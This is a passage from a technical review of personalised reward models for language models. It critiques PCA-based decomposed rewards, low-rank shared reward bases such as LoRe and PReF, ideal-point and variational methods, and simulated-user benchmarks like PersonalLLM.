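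The problem is the value of c, which the derivation never gives. At t = 0, σ(t) has a slope of ¼, so 1 − σ(t) has a slope of −¼ and c = −¼. The equation becomes Σw = −8λw, so a nonzero w would be a direction with variance −8λ. Variance can't be negative, so the only solution is w = 0.

Keeping the ½ gives the correct approximation. Write μ for the mean difference vector, M for the mean of zzᵀ (the second moment) and I for the identity matrix. Then

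½μ − ¼Mw − 2λw = 0, so w = 2(M + 8λI)⁻¹μ.

The solution w is found by taking μ, the average difference between chosen and rejected answers, and shrinking it most along the directions where difference vectors are largest. Principal component analysis favours those same directions, so w is not generally a principal component. If the data are centred, as the derivation assumes, then μ = 0 and w = 0. The exact objective J gives the same answer, since it is concave and its slope at w = 0 is ½μ. Centring removes any consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers, so a linear reward model has nothing to learn.

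Luo and colleagues also state a version that rules out zero by requiring w to have length 1. Every principal component then satisfies the equation, but when w·z is small, the one with the least variance is best. Without a consistent difference to find, confident predictions are wrong too often to help, so the model does best by keeping its predictions close to 50%. Luo and colleagues call the link approximate and say it doesn't make the two problems equivalent. With the right sign, however, even the approximation favors low-variance components rather than the high-variance ones they use.

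Swapping the chosen and rejected answers doesn't change M, since (−z)(−z)ᵀ = zzᵀ, so the choices affect the components only through μ. The software uses the covariance M − μμᵀ, which makes preferences harder to find because subtracting μμᵀ reduces the variance along μ, the direction in which chosen answers differ most consistently from rejected ones.

With Gemma-2B, the first principal component picked the right answer in 73.5% of cases on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, about the same as the 73.3% for a single head trained on the same 550,000 pairs. Luo and colleagues interpret this as support for their derivation. A more likely explanation is that the backbone was already a reward model. Its earlier training would have pushed good and bad answers apart in the embedding, so the largest differences between answers may already have run along the direction it uses for scoring.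 If so, preference choices shaped the first component through the backbone's training, before the principal component analysis began.

### Matching components with named attributes

RewardBench contains 2,985 comparisons, which Luo and colleagues group into chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to write a second benchmark, Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR). In one item, a user requests an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers nutrition and history and is better under the criterion "incorporates verified nutritional facts and historical data". The other covers the economics of pizzerias and is better under a criterion about economic impact. Every preference in RPR reverses under another criterion, so reward models that aren't given the criterion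 score about 50% overall.

Luo and colleagues scored each component on five categories of criteria from RPR. The table compares the best component with the trained single head.

| RPR category | Gemma-2B, single head | Llama3-8B, single head | Gemma-2B, best component | Llama3-8B, best component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour and entertainment | 0.690 | 0.893 | 0.964 (head 9) | 0.952 (heads 7 and 37) |
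| User-friendliness | 0.506 | 0.719 | 0.798 (heads 9 and 26) | 0.899 (head 10) |
| Storytelling | 0.662 | 0.838 | 0.825 (head 12) | 0.912 (head 5) |
| Linguistic creativity | 0.817 | 0.875 | 0.885 (head 12) | 0.981 (head 37) |
| Scientific rigour | 0.881 | 0.940 | 0.881 (head 34) | 0.964 (head 0) |

The striking Gemma-2B result for humour comes from an uneven comparison. The researchers tested the single head once in each category, but they tested a hundred components and reported the best one's score on the same items they used to choose it. Lee and colleagues also report the best head chosen on test data, but they label it an oracle, an upper bound that no real system could use. In one of their RewardBench tests, that oracle scored 91.8%, compared with 89.7% for weights fitted to ten examples.

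Small categories make the problem worse, and the published accuracies are consistent with categories of 80 to 104 items. If twenty heads each had a true accuracy of 0.80 and made independent errors on 80 items, the best would score about 0.88 by luck. Luck could therefore explain a gain like the one for creativity with Gemma-2B, from 0.817 to 0.885. It can't explain 0.964 for humour, since the best of a hundred heads guessing at random on a category of that size would score only about 0.64. Choosing the head on half the items and testing it on the other half would have removed the doubt.

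Head 9's high score on humour does not show that it detects humour specifically, since it is also joint best for user-friendliness. It may respond to something broader, such as an informal tone, that helps in both categories. Head 12 is likewise best for both storytelling and creativity. Luo and colleagues did not examine individual heads to find out what they represent, which they list as a limitation.

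On RewardBench, the best component scored well above the Gemma-2B single head on hard chat (0.660 against 0.467), somewhat above it on reasoning (0.821 against 0.759), and slightly below it on safety. With Llama3-8B, no category improved by more than 0.02. A single component seems to add less when the reward model is stronger.

In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) had earlier found stronger evidence that one component can match a nameable concept. They used pairs of everyday scenarios that crowdworkers had ranked by pleasantness, such as eating a sour apple or a laundry pod. They embedded each scenario with an OpenAI model, text-embedding-ada-002, and kept only the first principal component. They then used the labels only to determine which end of this component was the pleasant one and where to put the dividing line. This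 method ranked 73.9% of test pairs correctly, compared with 74.6% for BERT-large, an older language model, after fine-tuning on the full training set.

That figure comes from one of the better combinations among 14 models and five prompt wordings. Freire and colleagues also point out that the dataset provides supervision, because its creators chose scenarios that differ in pleasantness. When most of the variation in a dataset comes from one concept, the first component tends to capture it. Luo and colleagues used 550,000 pairs that cover many subjects and come from several sources, so one concept may not account for most of the variation. Freire and colleagues also computed components from the differences between paired scenarios, much as Luo and colleagues later did with answers. This worked slightly better on average than embedding each scenario separately, although Freire and colleagues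 say they have low confidence in that result.

### Adapting from a handful of examples

The adaptation test is fairer than the attribute match because a few examples set the weights, and nobody picks the best component after seeing the scores. Luo and colleagues used 5 examples per category for RPR and 15 for RewardBench, and repeated the Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B tests with 20 different draws of examples. They compared the components with the trained single head, their own version of HyRe's trained heads, and 100 random directions weighted the same way as the components.

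| Backbone and benchmark | Single head | HyRe heads | Random heads (uniform) | Random heads (Gaussian) | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, RPR | 0.714 | 0.721 | 0.848 | 0.771 | 0.900 |
| Gemma-2B, RewardBench | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.787 | 0.786 | 0.814 |
| Llama3-8B, RPR | 0.844 | 0.832 | 0.823 | 0.875 | 0.931 |
| Llama3-8B, RewardBench | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.857 | 0.868 | 0.885 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, RPR | 0.746 | – | 0.630 | – | 0.796 |
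| Gemma-2-9B-it, RewardBench | 0.759 | – | 0.770 | – | 0.830 |

The principal components score highest in every row of the results table. For Gemma-2-9B-it, Luo and colleagues write that the components beat the single head by 7.8% on RewardBench and 26% on RPR, but their table shows gains of 7.1 and 5.0 percentage points. The larger figures match the relative gains over random heads, so Luo and colleagues probably named the wrong baseline in the text.

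The random heads are the most informative control. With Gemma-2B on RPR, the components gain 0.186 over the single head, and uniformly drawn random heads gain 0.134, or 72% as much. On RewardBench with the same backbone, random heads achieve about two thirds of the gain. Random heads are drawn without using preference data, so most of the improvement in these tests comes from having many different heads and a few examples to weight them. A likely reason is that a sum of many random directions, each weighted by its average lead on the examples, also points roughly along the average difference vector, with some noise.

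The 72% figure is not stable, however. Random heads drawn from a Gaussian distribution gain only 0.057 in the same test, or 31% of what the components gain. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, uniform and Gaussian directions should behave almost identically if both are centred on zero. The gap of 0.077 between them suggests that the result depends heavily on the particular draw or on some detail of the software. With Llama3-8B, the order reverses on RPR, where Gaussian heads do better than the single head and uniform heads do worse.

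The HyRe column is weaker evidence about HyRe than it seems. In this version, adaptation barely changed the results, and the standard deviation across the 20 draws was 0.000. The trained heads must have ranked almost all the answers identically, so reweighting them could make little difference. Lee and colleagues warn that reweighting has no effect if the heads collapse in this way, and their own heads disagreed far more.

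Several results still favour the components. On RPR, they beat the better set of random heads by 0.052 with Gemma-2B and by 0.056 with Llama3-8B, both at least twice the standard deviation across draws. The clearest case is Gemma-2-9B-it on RPR, where components reach 0.796 while random heads fall to 0.630, well below the single head. This backbone is a chat model, so reward-model training had not organised its embeddings. The components probably do better because the first 50 hold much of the variation between answers. Restricting five examples to this space removes noise that random directions let in.

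Weighted combinations also did better than hand-picked heads in one case. With Gemma-2B on RPR, the best head for each category scores 0.871 on average, even though those heads were selected on the test items, while a combination weighted using five examples scores 0.900. With Llama3-8B, the hand-picked heads stay slightly ahead, at 0.943 against 0.931. The Gemma-2B result fits the view that the value lies in the space as a whole.

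Some of the smaller differences deserve little weight. Luo and colleagues score the Llama3-8B single head at 0.862 on RewardBench in the attribute comparison and 0.871 in the adaptation test, without explaining the change. The components' lead of 0.014 in that row is not much larger than this discrepancy. The lead also comes entirely from hard chat, which rises from 0.684 to 0.755, while the other three categories fall slightly. The examples come from the test data, and Luo and colleagues don't say whether they excluded them from scoring. Only 5 of the 80 or more items in a category are examples, so including them would raise the components' scores by about one percentage point at most, and random heads would benefit too.

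More examples improved results, up to about 15 on RewardBench, but increasing the number of heads beyond 100 helped little. With only three examples, results were unstable and fewer heads sometimes worked better, since a small sample can easily lead to a large weight on the wrong direction.

### Categories in place of people

Luo and colleagues describe this test as adaptation to new users, but each "user" is a benchmark category. The five examples for humour all reward humour, and so do the items that follow. A real person might want jokes in a birthday message but not in a tax question, and would sometimes choose carelessly. RPR has very little of this noise. In small checks by Pitis and colleagues, people who knew the criterion agreed with the intended preference at least 95% of the time. They note that two annotators may agree only about 65% of the time on ordinary preference pairs. With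 that much disagreement, five examples contain much less information about what a user prefers.

RewardBench is even less a test of personal taste. Many of its reasoning items compare correct code with faulty code, and nobody prefers the faulty version. Fitting weights to these items may be useful, but it adapts a reward model to a type of task rather than to a person.

Luo and colleagues don't state whether the prompt included the criterion. The test resembles learning a hidden taste only if the criterion was left out, so that the five examples had to reveal which quality counted. Otherwise, the examples only had to improve the use of an instruction that was already there. The single head's score of 0.844 with Llama3-8B is closer to what Pitis and colleagues found for ordinary reward models that were given the criterion (about 0.87) than for those that weren't (about 0.5). But five selected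 categories could easily differ from the whole benchmark, so the scores don't establish whether the prompt included the criterion.

Luo and colleagues also study how attributes relate to each other by correlating the 100 fitted weights for each category with those for the others. Storytelling correlates at about 0.87 with both humour and linguistic creativity, and they suggest that some of these attributes may be redundant. Scientific rigour correlates negatively with storytelling (−0.35) and with RewardBench's chat category (−0.46), which they interpret as a possible conflict between preferences.

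Because each head appears with its reverse, these correlations mostly measure whether the average difference vectors of two categories point the same way. GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the answers and the criteria in RPR, so a correlation of 0.87 may mean that its funny answers and its storytelling answers share a style. Testing whether people who enjoy humour also enjoy stories would require choices from the same people on both.

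### What later work adds

None of the later studies covered here that build on Decomposed Reward Models repeats the principal component analysis. Sun and van der Schaar call the method highly interpretable in their survey, but Sun also co-wrote the original paper. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with the original paper, calls the method promising but cautions that its effectiveness depends on the choice of embedding model. The table supports this caution, with adapted accuracy on RPR ranging from 0.796 to 0.931 across the three backbones.

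*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a follow-up test. It extended the RPR test to seven categories, with 50 examples for each. Its reward model has 20 trained heads and a router, a small network that weights the heads according to the prompt. In one version, penalties during training made the router rely on a few heads at a time and kept the heads' scores from moving together. Adaptation raised this version's accuracy by 25.8 percentage points, to 72.1%. The same design without the penalties gained 9.6 points, and HyRe gained 6.0. As with the random heads, the benefit from the examples depended on how different the heads were from one another.

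The same experiments cast doubt on the baseline used to judge the components. Wang and colleagues trained two single heads on the same fixed backbone, each with a different preference dataset. One head was 30% accurate on humour and 76% on scientific rigour, while the other was 89% accurate on humour and 29% on rigour. The 0.690 for humour in Luo and colleagues' comparison may therefore reflect the mixture of training data as much as any limit of a single reward direction.

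Researchers could run a simple control to test how much the choices contribute to the components. They would shuffle which answer in each pair counts as chosen, recompute the components and repeat the adaptation test. Shuffling would leave M unchanged and bring μ close to zero. If accuracy stayed near 0.900, the recorded choices add almost nothing to the basis, and unjudged pairs of answers would work just as well.

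## Learning a shared reward basis from many people's choices

Principal component analysis ignores who made each choice. Several research groups have instead built a reward basis from choices linked to the users who made them. They assume that people care about roughly the same things but weigh them differently.

If R₁ to R_K are the functions in the basis, user u has K weights, and their reward is

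r_u(x,y) = w_u1 R₁(x,y) + … + w_uK R_K(x,y).

If every function is linear in the embedding, the user's reward direction is the product Vw_u, as before.

Sharing the functions leaves far fewer parameters to learn than fitting a separate reward direction for each person. But each person's reward has to be a linear combination of the K functions, so if a newcomer has a taste that the basis lacks, the model can't learn it however many choices they make.

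Three groups proposed almost the same model at about the same time in 2025. Bose and colleagues call theirs LoRe, and Shenfeld and colleagues call theirs PReF. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues describe the third, a reward-feature model, in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. Eldagla and colleagues later modified LoRe to make Reward Basis Decomposition.

| Method | Basis functions | User weights | Penalty in the published objective |
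|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Linear functions of frozen embeddings | Non-negative, sum to one | None |
| PReF | Outputs of a language model with 0.5 billion parameters | Any sign | On the length of each user's weight vector |
| Reward-feature model | Outputs of a language model with 2 billion parameters | Any sign | None |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | Linear functions of frozen embeddings | Any sign, split into a shared part and a personal deviation | On the length of the population direction and of each deviation |

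### Roots in psychology and recommender systems

The model dates from 1960, when the psychologist Ledyard Tucker proposed representing objects as points in a space and each person as an arrow. A person prefers whichever object lies further along their arrow. If the objects are answers and each arrow is a reward direction, this is the linear reward model with a separate direction for each person.

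Clyde Coombs had suggested a different model in 1950, in which a person is also a point in the space, called their ideal point, and prefers the object closer to it. Unlike Tucker's model, this allows someone to prefer a moderate amount of a quality to either more or less of it. Suppose the space has one dimension, the length of an answer. Under Tucker's model, someone who prefers 200 words to 50 must also prefer 800 words to 200. Under Coombs's model, their ideal may be 200 words, in which case they prefer 200 to both 50 and 800. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that ideal-point models have a long history in both political science and psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits.

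The low-rank table of scores comes from recommender systems. Bose and colleagues trace LoRe to collaborative ranking, which uses other people's choices to infer a person's missing preferences within a fixed catalogue of items such as films.

### Fitting the functions and the weights together

LoRe starts with a reward model that someone else has already trained, and uses it only to turn prompts and answers into embeddings. A single matrix then maps each embedding to K scores. Training adjusts this matrix and all the user weights together to minimise

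Σ_u (1/n_u) Σ log(1 + exp(−w_u·d)),

where n_u is the number of choices user u made, the inner sum runs over those choices, and d lists the K score gaps between the chosen and rejected answers. Dividing by n_u gives every user the same influence. Eldagla and colleagues leave out this division, so someone with 200 choices counts ten times as much as someone with 20.

Learning the functions and the weights together is harder than fitting an ordinary reward model, because the model multiplies them. For one user, one pair and one basis function, let φ be the function's score gap between the chosen and rejected answers, and λ the user's weight. The model predicts the observed choice with probability σ(λφ). This probability is 0.73 when both numbers are 1 or both are −1, but only 0.5 at the halfway point, where both are 0. In a convex problem, the point halfway between two equally good solutions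 is always at least as good. This problem is therefore not convex, and training can get stuck in a solution that small changes can't improve, even though a better one exists elsewhere.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the results of such training depended heavily on the random starting values, so they compute a starting point instead. They arrange the choices in a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each preference pair, then apply singular value decomposition and keep the K largest singular values. This gives initial weights for each user and initial scores for each pair. They then train a neural network to reproduce the pair scores from the text. Finally, they adjust the network and the user weights together to maximize the probability of the choices, with a penalty on large user weights. Leaving out either the decomposition or the penalty made performance vary more from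 run to run.

The published algorithm records a choice of the first answer as 1 and of the second as 0, which looks questionable because the order of the answers is arbitrary. With this coding, swapping two answers can change people's starting weights. Using 1 and −1 would be safer, because a swap would then only reverse the sign of a column and leave the weights unchanged. The final step may correct for the problem, since the likelihood doesn't depend on the order.

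Longer training may also help different random starts reach the same solution. Eldagla and colleagues fitted their model to Community Alignment from ten random starts and compared the resulting population directions by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. After 1,500 steps the average cosine was 0.82, low enough that the runs could easily be mistaken for several distinct solutions. After 10,000 steps it was 0.9999.

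Eldagla and colleagues also found two faults in the software released with LoRe. The first was that the code stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answers reached the embedding model with brackets and quotation marks around them. A reward model could then distinguish the two by their formatting. Every function in the basis converged on the direction that encoded this formatting, which destroyed the differences between functions that the method needs. The second fault was in an optional penalty meant to pull the basis towards the original reward model's direction. The code loaded a column from an unrelated internal layer instead. According to Eldagla and colleagues, correspondence with LoRe's developers indicates that the formatting fault affected the published accuracies. Neither fault is part of the method as Bose and colleagues describe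 it.

### Fitting a newcomer

Once the basis is fixed, ordinary logistic regression on the score differences within each pair gives a new person's K weights. The problem is convex, so a computer can solve it quickly and reliably.

A few choices rarely determine K weights. If a newcomer has made five choices and the basis has six functions, some set of weights usually predicts all five correctly. Doubling those weights makes the same predictions with more confidence, which raises the likelihood, so the weights grow indefinitely without some restriction. The estimate of the newcomer's preferences then depends largely on that restriction.

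In the rice question from the start, suppose the basis has one function for brevity and one for politeness. The newcomer has made only one choice, the blunt answer, and the score gaps for that choice are 0.6 for brevity and −0.6 for politeness.

- LoRe's weights must be non-negative and sum to one, so the best fit is (1, 0). The newcomer likes brevity and is indifferent to politeness.
- PReF's penalty favours short weight vectors, so the best fit is (c, −c) for some positive c. The newcomer dislikes politeness exactly as much as they like brevity.
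- Reward Basis Decomposition starts from the population's weights. If these are (1, 1), the best fit is (1 + c, 1 − c). When c is below 1, the newcomer likes politeness, but less than most people do.

These correspond to the three people in the first table, on a smaller scale. Given two equally long answers, LoRe would assign each a 50% chance of being chosen, PReF would predict the less polite one, and Reward Basis Decomposition would predict the politer one if c is below 1. More choices would eventually remove the differences between PReF and Reward Basis Decomposition, but few-shot adaptation depends on the predictions made before then.

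### Why signs matter

LoRe's restriction on weights also limits the preferences it can represent, however much data is available. With only one basis function, each user's single weight must equal 1, so everyone has the same reward. Eldagla and colleagues point out that even if the weight could be any non-negative number, one function would still rank answers in the same order for everyone.

In the earlier example, a hundred people compare equally long answers, half with the reward direction (0, 2) and half with (0, −2). If weights can be negative, one function along (0, 1) describes them all, with weights of 2 and −2. LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so it needs two functions, such as (0, 2) and (0, −2). Someone with a weight of 0.5 on each is indifferent to politeness.

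LoRe needs only one extra function to represent both likes and dislikes, not twice as many. Users whose directions lie in a plane always fit inside some triangle, and users in a three-dimensional space fit inside a tetrahedron. Each corner corresponds to a function, so the plane requires three functions and the three-dimensional space requires four. LoRe with K + 1 functions can therefore represent any group of users that K functions can represent when their weights can be positive or negative. On simulated users with opposing tastes, Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe with two functions matched their method with one.

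The restriction causes more trouble for newcomers, whose directions may lie outside the shape. Suppose the two corners are Ana's direction, (2, 0), and Ben's, (0, 2). A newcomer with the direction (2, −1) likes brevity and dislikes politeness, but the closest blend is Ana's direction alone. Between two equally long answers that differ by 0.6 in politeness, the newcomer would pick the politer one 35% of the time, but the model predicts 50%. The model would fit this newcomer better only if training had happened to place the corners further out.

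### Separating what people share from what they don't

Because weights can be positive or negative, it is also natural to describe people by how they differ from the average. Reward Basis Decomposition writes each user's weights as w_u = w̄ + δ_u, where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is the user's own deviation. The population direction is Vw̄, and setting every deviation to zero leaves a single reward model for the whole population. Comparing this model's held-out accuracy with the full model's shows how much the deviations contribute.

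The choices alone can't determine the split, since adding something to w̄ and subtracting it from every δ_u changes no prediction. The penalty settles the matter. Averaged over users, it is

λ_pop |Vw̄|² + λ_δ × mean of |Vδ_u|².

For any given set of user directions, the penalty is smallest when the population direction equals the average user direction multiplied by λ_δ/(λ_pop + λ_δ). Eldagla and colleagues chose λ_pop = 0.01 and λ_δ = 10, which makes this factor 0.999, so the population direction is almost exactly the average of the users' directions. If deviations were not penalized, the factor would be zero and each user's direction would consist entirely of their deviation. The split between population direction and deviations is therefore only meaningful when λ_δ is well above λ_pop.

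The penalty also has an advantage over PReF's because it depends only on the directions Vw̄ and Vδ_u. Scaling up a basis function and scaling down its weights to match therefore doesn't change it. PReF penalises the weights themselves, so training can lower its penalty by scaling up the functions, without changing anyone's predicted preferences.

### Ideal points and latent codes

An earlier method, *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024), instead represents each person by an ideal point, as Coombs did. A neural network f places every prompt and answer in a space where distance is meant to match human judgement. The method also learns K prototype points in this space, p₁ to p_K. Each user's ideal point a_u is a blend of the prototypes, with non-negative weights that sum to one. The user tends to prefer whichever answer is closer to a_u.

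This model turns out to be closer to a reward basis than it looks. Write f for an answer's position and f(a_u) for the position of the user's ideal point. A reward that falls with squared distance is

−|f − f(a_u)|² = 2f(a_u)·f − |f|² − |f(a_u)|².

The last term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels. This leaves a weighted sum of the coordinates of f, plus the squared length of f with a weight of −1 for everyone. That fixed term lets the model represent a person who wants a moderate amount of something. A reward basis can represent the same tastes if one of its functions measures squared length.

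The practical difference is that newcomers are harder to fit. A newcomer's prototype weights pass through the network f before they affect the reward, so finding them is no longer logistic regression and can have several local optima. In a second version by Chen and colleagues, the ideal point depends on the prompt, and the reward depends on the angle between the ideal point and the answer. The prototype weights enter this version linearly, and Bose and colleagues show that it is a special case of their own model. Like LoRe, both versions have trouble with newcomers who lie outside the range of the prototypes. For someone who has made no choices, Chen and colleagues suggest using the average of the known users.

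Variational preference learning does without individually fitted weights. In this method, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced, a neural network called an encoder reads a set of one user's past choices and outputs a probability distribution over a latent code z, a list of numbers that stands for the user's tastes. A second network scores an answer given the prompt and z. Training maximises

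E[log P(choice | z)] − KL(q(z | past choices) ‖ p(z)),

where q is the encoder's distribution, p is a fixed prior distribution and the average E is over codes drawn from q. The term KL measures how far q has moved from p. The encoder therefore gains by making a code specific to a user only if this improves predictions enough to pay for the move.

The encoder computes a new person's code, z, in one pass, without any fitting. Because it outputs a distribution, it can also represent uncertainty about that person, which a system could use to decide what to ask next. The reward can depend on z in any way the second network can learn, so it need not be a sum of separate functions. This flexibility makes the method less suited to finding hidden dimensions, because no single number in z has to correspond to a fixed way of scoring answers.

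The encoder must also have learned in advance how to use the choices it receives, whereas logistic regression uses each new choice directly. When Bose and colleagues gave the encoder more examples from new users, its codes hardly changed, and they observed the same with PAL.

Poddar and colleagues point out another problem that affects all of these methods. If a user's choices are perfectly consistent, they don't limit how large the rewards should be, so one person's rewards may end up on a much larger scale than another's. This can disrupt training when a single assistant learns from many people's rewards, though it does no harm when a model only predicts choices. To fix it, they replace the raw reward with one based on pairwise classification, which stays within fixed limits.

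By Bose and colleagues' formulas, LoRe is much smaller than PAL and variational preference learning with five functions or prototypes and 643 users. It has about 24,000 trainable parameters, while the other two each have about 2.4 million. LoRe's advantage over variational preference learning shrinks as users are added, contrary to Bose and colleagues' claim that it is greatest with many users, because LoRe stores parameters for each user and variational preference learning does not. With five functions, LoRe would become larger than variational preference learning at about 470,000 users.

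### More people or more choices from each?

Whoever collects the data has to decide how to divide a budget between recruiting people and questioning them at length. Barreto and colleagues prove a result about this. Suppose m raters, drawn at random from a population, each make n choices. For any fixed model, compare its average loss on these data with its average loss on the whole population, after scaling losses to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by no more than

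(1/3m) [g + √(g² + 18gm(a/n + b))], where g = ln(2/δ).

Here a is how much the loss varies between one person's choices, averaged over people, and b is how much the average loss varies between people. Asking each person more questions shrinks a/n but does not change b, and only adding more people can reduce the effect of b. The table shows an example with a = 0.04, b = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

| Raters | Choices per rater | Total choices | Largest likely gap |
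|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.043 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.006 |

With 100 raters, collecting ten times as many choices barely reduces the gap. Spreading the same 10,000 choices over 1,000 raters cuts it to about a quarter, and the formula gives its smallest value when every choice comes from a newly sampled rater.

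Collecting only one choice per person would be a mistake when learning a reward basis. The formula describes how accurately the data measure a given model's loss, but learning a basis also requires estimating each person's unknown weights. If fifty people like politeness and fifty dislike it, one choice from each can't distinguish them from a hundred people who don't care about it. Barreto and colleagues' account of how the theory covers newcomers assumes that the model can get extra choices from each person to fit their weights. It seems more sensible to collect enough choices from each person to roughly estimate their K weights, and to use any remaining budget to add more people.

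A second theorem covers the model that training selects, rather than one fixed in advance. Its guarantee weakens with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models that training could have chosen. The paper's general upper bound on that logarithm grows with the number of users times the number of prompts times the square of the number of possible answers, which is far larger than any dataset. The paper also derives a tighter guarantee for logistic regression on the concatenated embeddings of the user, prompt and answers. But in that model the user embedding can only add a fixed tendency to pick the first or second answer, so this guarantee has little bearing on differences in taste.

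According to the theory, personal models are useful when people disagree. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a model that doesn't distinguish between people can satisfy at most 51% of them, while one fitted to each person's taste could satisfy everyone. If everyone agrees, personal models bring no benefit and may require more data.

### Why the same pairs should go to several people

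Barreto and colleagues' theorem assumes that each rater judges freshly drawn pairs, so it doesn't address whether raters should see the same ones. PReF's starting point depends on whether they do. Suppose choices are coded as 1 and −1, with 0 for pairs a user never saw. The decomposition then compares two users by counting the shared pairs on which they agree and subtracting those on which they disagree. If no two users share a pair, every comparison is zero, and the decomposition returns individual users, starting with the one who made the most choices, instead of anything they have in common.

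LoRe and the other embedding-based methods can work without people judging the same pairs, because they treat two pairs with similar difference vectors as nearly the same question. Their results therefore depend on the embedding. Suppose Ana picks the shorter answer about freezing rice, and Ben picks the warmer answer about a bereavement. They may have different tastes, or everyone may prefer short answers about cooking and warm answers about grief. If both had judged both pairs and still disagreed, the prompts could not explain the difference, although careless choices still might.

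Shenfeld and colleagues say that most available datasets lack this overlap, which leaves the learning problem without a definite solution. They could not use PRISM's original choices for this reason, so they had a language model simulate PRISM's participants, with 50 simulated users judging each pair. Even then, only about 3% of the possible combinations of user and pair had a judgment. Collecting overlapping judgments also means that a fixed budget covers fewer prompts.

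### Choosing the number of functions

A basis with too few functions treats people with different preferences as if they were the same. Barreto and colleagues warn that a basis with too many can turn into a separate reward model for each rater, with functions that don't carry over to a newcomer. Each extra function also adds a weight to estimate from the newcomer's few choices.

Bose and colleagues try values of K from 2 to 50 and keep the one that predicts best on held-out validation data. The conference version of *PAL* also uses cross-validation to set the model's complexity. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest a method that needs less computation: plotting the singular values of the user-by-pair matrix in decreasing order and looking for the elbow where they level off. On their simulated version of PRISM, the elbow came at about six functions, and using more brought little improvement when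 each new user made 40 choices. If each new user makes only five choices, fewer functions might work better. A validation test should therefore give the model the same number of choices per person as it will have in use, since testing on users with many choices could favour too large a basis.

Penalties can make the exact value of K less important. Eldagla and colleagues tuned their penalties with K = 8 and kept the same settings for values of K from 1 to 20. Their method's accuracy on Community Alignment hardly changed. Barreto and colleagues built simulated users from 13 known features and found that a model with 32 learned functions worked well, even when the users disagreed strongly. So the value of K that gives the best predictions can be well above the number of dimensions along which people differ.

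The number of basis functions, K, need not equal the number of reasons behind people's choices. Suppose everyone values accuracy, fluency and helpfulness in the same proportions, and people differ only over politeness. Two functions are then enough, one that combines the three shared reasons and one for politeness. Adding more users with these preferences does not change this, because the model can fit their choices without separating accuracy from fluency.

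## Experiments with simulated users

A model can predict choices well without separating the reasons behind them, so researchers need data in which they already know the reasons. They get it by simulating users and deciding in advance what each one likes. These preset tastes are called planted preferences.

If a method finds no personal differences in a real dataset, either people's choices contain none or the method missed them. The second explanation becomes less likely if the same method recovers planted differences from a similar amount of similar data. But recovering a planted preference doesn't show whether real people have one. Simulated users who weigh ten qualities will fit a basis of ten functions whether or not any human chooses that way. The test is also easier when the simulated users follow the same equations as the method.

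### Users mixed from ten reward models

*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with answers from eight language models. Ten existing reward models score every answer. Each simulated user has ten non-negative weights that sum to one, and the user's score for an answer is the weighted sum of the reward models' scores. The table of users' scores therefore has a rank of at most ten, and the weights obey the same restriction that LoRe imposes.

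Each user's weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how evenly they are spread. A user's largest weight is at least the sum of their squared weights, and that sum averages (1 + α)/(1 + 10α) across users. At α = 0.001, the largest weight therefore averages at least 0.99, so almost every user is a copy of one of the reward models.

Bose and colleagues trained LoRe on 45 choices from each of 1,000 of these users, then fitted weights for 1,000 new users from nine choices each. Every choice was between the answers that the user scored highest and lowest out of eight. The table gives accuracy for the new users on prompts that were not in the training data.

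| α | Average largest weight | One shared reward | Variational preference learning | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | at least 0.99 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| 0.01 | at least 0.92 | 87.2% | 84.1% | 87.1% | 93.6% |
| 0.1 | at least 0.55 | 93.1% | 92.8% | 91.8% | 96.1% |

When users are most diverse, LoRe makes about half as many errors as the shared reward. Its lead shrinks from 6.9 to 3.0 percentage points as users become more alike. Barreto and colleagues, who also built known preferences into their data, likewise report that personal models help more when raters differ more.

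However, the new users closely resemble the training users. At α = 0.001, about 100 of the 1,000 training users follow each reward model, so each new user has nearly the same preferences as about 100 of them. A new user's nine choices only have to show which of ten types the user belongs to, and the choices contain no mistakes. Zollo and colleagues observed tight clustering around the ten models at α = 0.01, which they describe as too low, and used 0.05 in their own experiments. Two of the three settings in the table are at or below 0.01. Bose and colleagues call the third "near uniform", although its users still put more than half their weight on one reward model on average.

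The shared reward's score of 86.4% also shows how similar these users' preferences are. The users are ten reward models trained for similar purposes, and they mostly rank the same answers best and worst out of eight, so personalisation can add at most about 14 points.

LoRe's success shows that linear functions of a single model's embeddings can approximate the ten reward models well enough to predict most choices, which the construction doesn't guarantee. The benchmark would also suit a test of whether LoRe finds the ten original reward models, because it has users at almost every corner of the space of weights, as the uniqueness theorems require. Bose and colleagues report only accuracy, which doesn't show whether LoRe finds those models.

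It is unclear whether the formatting fault in LoRe's released software affected these figures. Eldagla and colleagues describe the fault in connection with PRISM and don't discuss PersonalLLM. Imperfect scores don't rule out an effect, since the published PRISM scores were also far from perfect and the fault reportedly affected them.

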